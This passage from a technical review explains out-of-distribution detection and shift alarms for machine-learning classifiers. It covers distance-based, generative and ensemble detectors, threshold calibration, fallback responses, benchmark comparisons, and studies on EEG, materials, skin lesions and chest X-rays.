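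The Mahalanobis method models the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption on several ImageNet classifiers in *Mahalanobis++* and found that it can be badly wrong. In some networks, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, and inputs with short vectors were scored as similar to the training data regardless of where they came from.

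The detector often misses black or single-colour images, such as those from a covered camera lens, because they barely activate the network and so have short feature vectors. In a network with 1,024 features, the training examples have an average distance of exactly 1,024 from their own class averages, because of the way Σ is computed. A feature vector near zero is at a distance of about μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c, which may be much less than 1,024. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before step 1, which consistently improved detection across 44 classifiers. A brightness limit, like the one Dario and colleagues applied to their runway images, would also catch a black frame.

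Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption. They store the features of the training images, scaled to length 1, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest one:

r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖, where z(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. With k = 1, one stray photograph of a deer in the training data could make every similar deer look familiar. A large k prevents this but makes rare valid conditions look strange. The Singapore driving data had only 287 snapshots on a roundabout, so with k = 1,000 the thousandth neighbour of any roundabout scene would be a scene from some other kind of road.

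Both distances depend on the network having learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but standard training does not specifically train it to do so. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. No other distance would have helped much. Where the features differed, usually only a few directions were informative, and the rest added noise. Keeping only the best directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the unfamiliar data. The best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image also made detection of other kinds worse.

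### Models of the inputs

A detector can model the inputs themselves instead of using the classifier. For example, a generative model can learn a probability density p(x) from unlabelled familiar data. The score is −log p(x), so an improbable input counts as unfamiliar.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported a surprising case in which a model assigned higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. The model, Glow, was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested on pictures of house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per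 image in favour of the house numbers. When a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, it did not assign the photographs a higher likelihood.

Two other types of generative model gave the same result, so the problem was not specific to Glow. A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how it can happen. With 3,072 independent variables of mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where they are all zero, but random samples almost never fall near that point because their squared length is nearly always close to 3,072. An input near zero therefore has a very high likelihood even though it is very atypical. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as one way an unfamiliar input can get a higher likelihood than the training data. According to *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), the effect is most pronounced when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the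 familiar ones.

A better generative model is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues give an example with one variable, where familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the true familiar density has an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −10 assigns lower density to larger values across almost all inputs, and its AUROC is 0.92. They conclude that a detector should use the ratio of the two densities, but that requires knowing the unfamiliar density. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the true density's would stay at 0.86. The true density is therefore a safer choice than the wrong model for a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

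An autoencoder is simpler. It compresses each input to a short code, rebuilds the input from the code, and learns from familiar data to do this accurately. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

Suppose every image familiar to an autoencoder has two pixels of equal brightness, between 0.3 and 0.9, and the code is their average. The autoencoder rebuilds the image (0.8, 0.8) exactly, with an error of 0. It rebuilds (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.16, so the detector flags that image. But it also rebuilds a black image (0, 0) exactly, although no familiar image was that dark. An autoencoder tends to miss unfamiliar inputs that are easy to rebuild, and to flag familiar ones with a lot of fine detail. The SMIRK emergency brake uses a detector of this type.

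According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative detectors still perform worse than those built on classifiers. Newer generative detectors use diffusion models. DiffGuard, for example, turns an image into noise and back, then examines the result. One advantage of a separate model for a safety case is that it does not rely on the classifier's features. If the classifier cannot distinguish a dog from a cat, a detector using its features will probably fail on the same image. Hodge and colleagues similarly contrast detectors built into a model, which are efficient but tied to its performance, with detectors wrapped around it, which provide an independent check.

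### Changing the training

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its score can be the disagreement between them. With H for entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, this is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two networks classify an image and one assigns probability 1 to "cat" while the other assigns probability 1 to "dog", their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement, which is the difference, is 1 bit. If both networks predict 50/50, the average is the same, but each separate prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. Disagreement therefore separates ambiguous familiar images from those whose class the training data don't determine, which a single network's largest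 probability cannot do.

The networks are a small sample of the rules that fit the data. A learner that kept every such rule could rely on unanimous agreement whenever the right rule was among them, but five networks may agree because they share a mistake. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even if unfamiliar inputs are just as common. In their test of a related method, which represents uncertainty about the last layer's weights, detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of a single network.

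Outlier exposure uses a second dataset, of images that the developer has chosen as unfamiliar. Training minimises

average loss on familiar examples + λ · average of H(U, p(x′)) on the chosen outliers

where U gives every class the same probability, H(U, p) is the cross-entropy between U and the network's prediction, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of one third each adds a penalty of 1.10, the minimum. An outlier with the logits (5, 1, 0) adds 3.02. The network thus learns to be unsure about outliers, and the largest probability becomes a better score. Liu and colleagues do the same with energy, penalising familiar examples whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another.

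The benefit depends on the chosen outliers resembling those that turn up later. Li and colleagues tested a similar method that gives the network an extra class for "anything else". They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

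Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10% and also lowered accuracy on familiar images. Diers and Pigorsch found no drop in accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate was 3% with or without it. They used photographs of food as outliers and started from a pretrained network, so the drop may depend on how close the outliers are to the familiar classes. A developer whose car has to keep working at nightfall should measure accuracy on dark images before and after adding outlier exposure.

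### Setting the threshold

The developer can set a threshold without any unfamiliar data. Liu et al. and Sun et al. both choose one that lets a high proportion of familiar inputs pass, typically 95%. With 1,000 familiar images, the developer places the threshold so that the 50 that look most unfamiliar score above it. The 1,000 images must not come from the training set, because a nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, would match each training image to its own stored copy at a distance of zero.

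Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention for comparing detectors. For a camera taking ten frames a second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. The term "FPR95" can also mislead. Many papers count "familiar" as the positive answer, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do. If an alarm is counted as the positive answer instead, the same figure is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

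Conformal calibration turns the choice of threshold into a guarantee. The developer scores n held-out familiar inputs, with higher scores meaning less familiar. For a new input with score s, the detector computes

p = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p ≤ α. If the new input is also familiar, and independent draws from one distribution produced all n + 1 inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm only if the new score is among the ten highest of 1,000. Since p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a false positive rate of one in 10,500, which the earlier example needed for half the alarms to be correct, requires at least 10,499 held-out inputs.

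The guarantee is an average over both possible held-out sets and conditions. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 1%, the true false positive rate for a particular set will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate can also differ between conditions. If 5% of familiar images show dusk, a detector could flag 16.2% of those and 0.2% of the others and still meet the 1% limit. A developer who needs the limit to hold at dusk has to calibrate on dusk images separately. The guarantee also depends on the IID assumption, so the held-out inputs must resemble those in operation. A thousand frames from one afternoon's drive contain far less information than a thousand frames from different days.

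Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses, because it uses only familiar inputs. Even if a detector scored inputs at random, calibration would hold its false alarms to 1%, but the detector would catch only 1% of unfamiliar inputs. Glow would do worse on house numbers. It rates them as more likely than familiar photographs, so a calibrated threshold would let nearly all of them through. The developer still has to test on unfamiliar examples to estimate the miss rate.

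### Run time and fallback

Sun and colleagues timed several detectors on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The times include running the classifier.

| Score | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Largest probability | 7.04 |
| Energy | 7.04 |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images | 10.31 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of training images | 7.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.83 |

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one, so only the Mahalanobis detector would be too slow on that hardware. The formula itself takes little compute, but Lee and colleagues' full version first changes each input slightly to reduce the distance it then measures. This requires an extra backward pass through the network, which may explain much of the time. An ensemble of five such networks would take about 35 milliseconds if they ran one after another.

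Memory can matter more on a small embedded computer. A nearest-neighbor detector that stores 2,048 features for each of a million training images needs about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that storing features for a random 1% of the images worked about as well, which would take about 80 megabytes. A Mahalanobis detector needs about 25 megabytes for its class averages and covariance matrix.

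Müller and Hein list three things a system can do after an alarm: decline to give a prediction, call for human intervention, or move to a safe state. Hodge and colleagues point out that the choice affects the architecture of the whole system, which has to route decisions in real time and deliver the alert.

Abstaining is easiest when the work can wait. If a model abstains on a scan, the scan can join the radiologist's ordinary queue. In a car, if the automatic emergency brake abstains, the driver still has to brake. The car's planning software also has to treat "no answer" differently from "no pedestrian", or flagging the input makes matters worse.

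Handing over control requires a person who can take it in time. At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds. If the driver needs that long to understand the situation, the car must drive itself safely for that distance on inputs the detector has just flagged as unfamiliar. Frequent false alarms also make the driver less attentive, as Axelsson expected they would security officers.

Stopping suits a delivery robot in a hospital corridor better than a car in the fast lane or an aircraft about to land. A developer can use two thresholds to match the response to the strength of the evidence. For a camera that takes 36,000 frames an hour, a calibrated false positive rate of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour, which might be tolerable if the car only increases its following distance. A rate of one in 10,000 means between three and four an hour, still far too many for emergency stops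 without confirmation from another sensor. A car that pulls over because its camera images look unfamiliar also needs a separate source of information to find the hard shoulder, since it cannot safely rely on the same camera and model.

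## Controlled comparisons of detectors

Researchers have to test a detector on unfamiliar inputs to estimate how many it misses. They have compared dozens of detectors this way, mostly on photographs, and the results depend heavily on which images they use.

### The standard design

In a typical comparison, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then mix held-out images from that dataset with images from other datasets, whose classes the classifier has never seen. Each detector scores every image, and the researchers report the AUROC. Many also report FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

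*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised this design because earlier papers had used different datasets and terms. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset, the "near" sets show other objects, such as apples and bottles, and the "far" sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, one near set has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the usual 1,000, and the other has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets include textures and photographs of wildlife.

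ImageNet's classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other classes resemble them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted ImageNet's out-of-distribution (OOD) sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. Because the near sets were chosen for being harder, detectors' lower scores on them are not evidence that resemblance makes detection harder.

Zhang and colleagues also separated tuning from testing in the new version of OpenOOD. Several earlier papers had chosen a detector's settings using the test images, which inflates its score. In the previous version of OpenOOD, some of the example outliers used for training came from the same classes as the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The new version draws its outliers for training, tuning and testing from separate classes. They ran nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none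 was best on every dataset. All of the methods had more trouble when the test images of known classes included covariate-shifted ones, such as blurred photographs.

Overlap between the datasets can distort the scores. Two datasets with different labels may contain the same objects, or even the same photograph. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one near set for CIFAR-10 and 1,305 from a far set because the images' content overlapped with the familiar classes.

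Suppose 20% of the "OOD" images actually show familiar objects. A perfect detector ranks the other 80% above every familiar image, but it can do no better than chance at separating the mislabelled 20% from the familiar images. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its FPR95 is 19%. Another detector might reach an AUROC of 0.95 by reacting to a difference in image compression between the two datasets. It would score higher than the perfect detector, but in use it would flag familiar objects whenever a camera saved its files differently.

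### Rankings that change with the data

Even among cleaned datasets, a detector can do very well on one and fail on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The developer supplies class names, and CLIP scores how well an image matches "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. These scores serve as the logits. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector missed on four OpenOOD tasks when set to accept 95% of familiar images.

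| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 60.0 | 19.4 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Largest logit | 72.7 | 14.5 | 61.5 | 23.5 |
| Energy | 97.0 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 34.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 0.2 |
| NegLabel | 46.2 | 36.1 | 88.7 | 69.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector is nearly perfect when the familiar images are digits, but no better than chance when they come from ImageNet. NegLabel compares each image with the class names and with thousands of dictionary words chosen to be unlike those names. It is the best of the five detectors on ImageNet and the worst on digits. These figures measure how well detectors find new classes, not whether an image was unlike CLIP's own training data, which came from the web and could include similar pictures.

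De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two properties of the logits. The level is how strongly the image matches its best class name. Softmax discards the level but keeps the sharpness, which is how far that match stands out from the others.

On ImageNet, the largest probability is informative because a familiar photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest. On a collection of 200 bird species, the largest logit separates familiar from OOD images almost perfectly, missing about 2% of OOD images, while the largest probability misses about 23%. Satellite images don't match any of their class names much better than the others, and the largest probability does little better than chance on them. Adding class names can also change which detector is better, even if the OOD images stay the same.

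Every detector missed at least 89% of OOD images on at least one of 17 familiar datasets. Replacing CLIP with other models of the same type changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

They convert the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images, then use the lowest of the three, so an image passes only if it looks ordinary on all of them. This needs no OOD images, and it cut the average gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3, so the choice of detector matters much less. But on ImageNet the miss rate of the largest-probability detector fell only from 60.0% to 53.9%, and they had developed the method on smaller samples of the same tasks. A high benchmark ranking is therefore weak evidence for a safety case unless the developer repeats the comparison on the system's own data and after each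 change of model.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because neither distance from the training features nor uncertainty about the class shows whether an input came from a different distribution.

In one of their experiments, they took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar features from OOD ones. They supplied the correct answers, which is far more help than any developer could give a detector. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on held-out images from the harder OOD sets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information, at least in a form that a linear classifier could use. The clearest example is the network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped, although it classified its own three classes with 95% accuracy.

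They also measured how much using too many features hurts detectors' performance. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD features together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best score. For the two transformer networks, this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier, but the best directions for one OOD set did not suit others.

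Detection improved only slowly with model size. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of new classes. Across 14 networks, detectors that used the logits let through more than 60% of OOD images on average. Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on some datasets but not consistently.

Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a nearest-neighbour detector can draw curved boundaries that a linear classifier can't. If a linear classifier can reach an AUROC near 0.95 on DINOv2's features, those features contain most of the information needed to detect OOD inputs, and the harder problem is finding it without OOD examples.

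Their criticism of existing methods still stands, but any replacement would need assumptions about what might turn up.

If they are right that confidence scores measure doubt about the known classes, the scores should be poor at finding unfamiliar inputs but useful for finding errors on familiar ones.

### Brain recordings and materials

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested both parts of that prediction. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk trained a network to judge whether two-second segments came from a normal or abnormal recording, using neurologist-labelled data from more than 2,300 people. They then altered copies of the test segments to imitate faults such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. Any difference in scores between a segment and its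 altered copy therefore came from the alteration.

| Alteration | Largest probability | Energy | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| About 10% of channels shuffled | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.754 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

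The values are AUROCs. The two scores from the classifier were mostly close to chance, as Li and colleagues would expect. The other two, likelihood and SITN, came from a generative model trained on the same recordings. Likelihood failed badly on smoothed signals, rating almost all of them as more typical than real ones, much as Glow did with house numbers. SITN instead uses the model to turn each segment back into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like the random noise used in training.

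Li and colleagues also doubt generative models, and showed that the training loss of a modern diffusion model could fail completely as a detector. The EEG results agree that likelihood is a poor test, but suggest that a generative model can work with a better one. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop SITN, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their alterations also changed the signal itself and did not introduce new classes, the case Li and colleagues found hardest.

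The researchers next looked at how the alarms affected the diagnosis. For each rule, the table shows the share of segments the system answered and its accuracy on those segments. In the mixed data, half the segments had the wrong sampling rate.

| Rule for abstaining | Familiar: answered | Familiar: accuracy | Mixed: answered | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
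| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Largest probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either one | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Without abstention, the overall accuracy of 67.5% implies about 54.5% on the altered segments, little better than guessing. SITN rejected more than 99% of the altered segments and restored the accuracy. The largest probability hardly helped with the altered segments but found many errors on familiar ones, both as predicted. Its one dangerous flaw was that accuracy fell again among the segments where the classifier was most confident.

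This is good evidence that a detector can prevent errors, but the test was easier than hospital use would be. Half of the mixed segments were OOD. If only one in 1,000 were altered, about 6% of SITN's alarms would be correct, because it also rejected 1.5% of familiar segments. A format rule could also catch a wrong sampling rate if the file records the rate. A rule would help less with swapped electrodes, for which SITN's AUROC was only 0.754.

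Detectors performed much worse in materials science. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index or stiffness. Each test withheld one group of materials, such as carbides, from training and treated it as OOD. Across 264 combinations of task, network and withheld group, all 15 detectors were close to chance on average, and the best had a mean AUROC of 0.531.

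Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers with the correct answers supplied, as Li and colleagues had done. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, these classifiers found differences that ordinary detectors missed. For the other three properties, they found no differences either. A small neural network did about as well as a linear classifier, so allowing curved boundaries made little difference in these networks. The withheld materials often differed in composition, but the networks that predicted the properties hadn't kept that information, probably because they could predict the property without it.

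Many of the missed shifts may have been harmless. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error was no larger on the withheld materials than on familiar ones. In the other 153, detectors tended to do better where the error had increased more. The increase in error accounted for 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUROC, and the fitted line rose by about 0.18 AUROC with each doubling of the error ratio.

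Detector scores track prediction failures to some extent. But developers can't use this relationship to determine in advance whether a detector will work, because calculating the increase in error requires the correct answers. Abstaining on the highest-scoring materials also gave only 14% to 37% of the benefit of abstaining on the worst predictions first.

### Red ink and black ink

A detector can also find one artefact and miss another of the same kind. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only images without ink marks. They then tested detectors on images with ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

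This is surprising because black ink looks less like a reddish lesion than red ink does. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues suggest that detectors similarly find artefacts more easily when they resemble what the network has learned to recognise.

The images with red ink might have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran two controls. They recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, and detection again tended to be worse when the chart did not match the lesions. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Detection was better for bright squares than for dark ones, but when they darkened the hearts in the training images, it was better for dark squares.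 This is strong evidence that the features a network learns affect what its detector finds.

Across 40 methods and seven benchmarks, most detectors did worse on artefacts of a dissimilar colour. On the real skin images, the average drop was 7.1 percentage points for methods that use hidden features and 1.5 for those that use the network's output or last hidden layer. Most of the output-based methods did poorly even on charts that matched the lesions, with an AUROC below 0.66. The Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.95 on those charts, but most of the output-based methods beat it on ink of a dissimilar colour. All these figures use each method's best settings, so a developer who had to choose settings without seeing the artefacts would probably do worse.

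The Mahalanobis formula may explain this, because it gives less weight to directions in which familiar features vary a lot. In these networks, the artefacts' colour tended to affect those same directions, so a large change in colour adds little to the distance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap between similar and dissimilar ink. The researchers had identified those directions using colour charts, so the choice transferred from one artefact to another, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. But both artefacts vary in colour, so this doesn't show that removing the same directions would help with a new camera or an unfamiliar disease.

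Varying the colours during training was less reliable. It narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and strong variation reduced accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

The missed marks could matter to patients, because classification accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 on those with black. A developer who tested only red ink would therefore overestimate the detector's protection. At a minimum, the test set should vary the colour, size and position of each artefact on the list.

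### Unfamiliar inputs or model errors?

Some of these experiments measure a detector's success by how many OOD inputs it finds, and others by how many wrong predictions it prevents. Guérin and colleagues prefer the second measure for safety monitors, and they call an input out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong.

Scoring monitors on OOD detection rather than on catching errors can change which one ranks higher. Suppose a model gets 5% of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 40% of 100 OOD inputs wrong, for a total of 45 + 40 = 85 errors. Monitor A flags exactly the 100 OOD inputs, so it catches 40 errors and discards 60 correct answers. Monitor B also flags 100 inputs, but only half of them are OOD, and 60 of them are errors. A has a perfect AUROC for OOD detection, but B catches 50% more errors. In experiments on common image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that ranking monitors by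 OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors.

The proposal changes how researchers score monitors more than how they build them. As Dario and colleagues note, many OOD detectors can also serve as error detectors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adds that classifiers usually misclassify some of their training examples. An OOD benchmark counts an alarm on such an example as a mistake, even though the alarm would have prevented an error.

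This also changes how to read some of Li and colleagues' results. Confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating ImageNet photographs of several objects from OOD images. That is a failure at OOD detection, but some of the false alarms on ImageNet photographs are useful if the classifier often names the wrong object in a crowded photograph. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and its confidence scores failed to flag more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so failing to flag an example does no harm when the model answers it correctly.

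Guérin and colleagues have the better target for preventing harm, but an error score depends on the mix of test inputs. On the familiar EEG segments, using the largest probability gave higher accuracy than SITN, although it also abstained more often. When half the segments were altered, SITN was far better. Based on the accuracies in the table, SITN becomes the more accurate of the two when about one segment in ten is altered. Nobody knows that share before deployment, so a monitor that scores better on a mostly familiar test set may offer almost no protection when conditions change.

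An error score also requires correct answers, which may be unavailable for the strangest inputs. For predictions such as a crystal's stiffness, the developer must first decide how large an error is acceptable. The score also counts an alarm as a mistake if the model got the input right by luck, although the developer might still want that alarm.

A developer can avoid relying on one target by reporting errors separately for familiar inputs and for each kind of shift, and by using more than one monitor. In the EEG experiment, abstaining when either score was suspicious gave 84.1% accuracy on both the familiar and the mixed data, but left about 13% of familiar segments unanswered.

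*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another target for a model that locates runways. Its monitor would check whether an image activates the internal features that the network's final layer has been shown to rely on, and would discard the prediction if they are absent. This could catch a confident answer on an image that looks normal but doesn't activate the runway features. The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but defines it differently from Guérin and colleagues. An image can activate all the expected features and still lead to a wrong position, so it would pass this monitor but be out of scope under their definition.

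## Experiments with alarms on batches and streams of inputs

A detector that scores one input at a time will miss most small shifts. Suppose a hospital replaces an X-ray machine and its scans become brighter by a fifth of a standard deviation. A detector that flags unusually bright scans at a 5% false positive rate would flag only 7.4% of the new ones. The average brightness of 400 scans typically varies by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The shift is four times that, so a test on the average would catch it about 99% of the time. However, the test can't raise an alarm until the hospital has taken enough scans, and it doesn't show which scans the model got wrong.

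### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test measures how plausible it is that two sets of inputs came from the same distribution. It usually has four steps:

1. Reduce each input to a few numbers, such as features from inside a network, the classifier's probabilities or only its predicted label.
2. Measure the difference between the recent inputs and a reference sample, usually held-out data from before deployment.
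3. Pool the two samples, split the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and measure the difference again. Do this, say, 999 times.
4. Count the random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value. Raise an alarm if it is at most 0.05.

If nothing has changed, the real split is no more special than a random one, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

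A common measure for step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar the inputs are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples:

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 · average κ(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different reference inputs, y and y′ are different recent inputs, and κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Developers often set σ from the median distance between inputs. If the reference values are 0 and 1, the recent values are 2 and 3, and σ = 1, then MMD² = 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 ≈ 0.53. The other two ways of pairing the four numbers give negative values, so the real split has the largest difference. But with only three possible splits, the p-value can't be lower than one in three, so such tests need larger samples.

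The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is an alternative that handles one feature at a time. For every value, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and takes the largest gap. With ten features, the developer can raise an alarm only when at least one has a p-value below 0.05/10, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this procedure on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered between 10% and 100% of the test images and gave each test from 10 to 10,000 images. The best version applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the classifier's ten probabilities. The table shows how often this version detected some of the shifts.

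| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Across all the shifts, the best version detected the shift 47% of the time with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The version that used only the predicted label managed 22% and 57%. These percentages are rough because the researchers repeated each experiment on only five random splits. A developer who has a classifier therefore already has most of what a shift alarm needs, provided that the system stores its probabilities as well as its predicted labels.

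The tests also detected shifts that did no harm. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from reference ones, then checked the original model's answers on the images the second classifier most clearly identified as new. This requires correct labels, but for 100 to 1,000 times fewer images than the whole sample contains.

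### Chest X-rays around the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied these methods to a real shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings such as pneumonia. Their main alarm combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's 14 outputs and used MMD to compare samples of 500 images from periods at least 30 days apart.

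The combined alarm fired after COVID-19 arrived, though with a delay, and also detected the end of the first wave. The classifier's measured performance hardly changed. The researchers measured it with AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier scores an image with a finding higher than one without it.

The researchers correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect shift. The classifier still performed well by AUROC, but that doesn't settle whether a hospital needed the alarm. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the AUROC does not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. The reference labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected its accuracy too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a drop in one of them. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the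 averages moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings moved more.

It is also unclear what set off the alarm. Patients with other illnesses stayed away during the first wave, so the test may have responded to their absence as well as to signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients, using samples of 4,000 images. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65. They could not explain this difference, which suggests that the alarm may protect some groups of patients less well than others. The classifier's outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination. Sensitivity also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the alarm fired once the researchers had added 40% more men, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology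 department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one would need months.

Shift alarms can also help keep performance estimates accurate. Suppose a hospital checks a model's answers for 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model is wrong for 8% of the men and 20% of the women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If women become 90% of the patients and the hospital keeps its old sampling plan, the measured rate stays at 9.2% while the real one rises to 18.8%. An alarm on the inputs would alert the hospital that its sampling plan needs to change.

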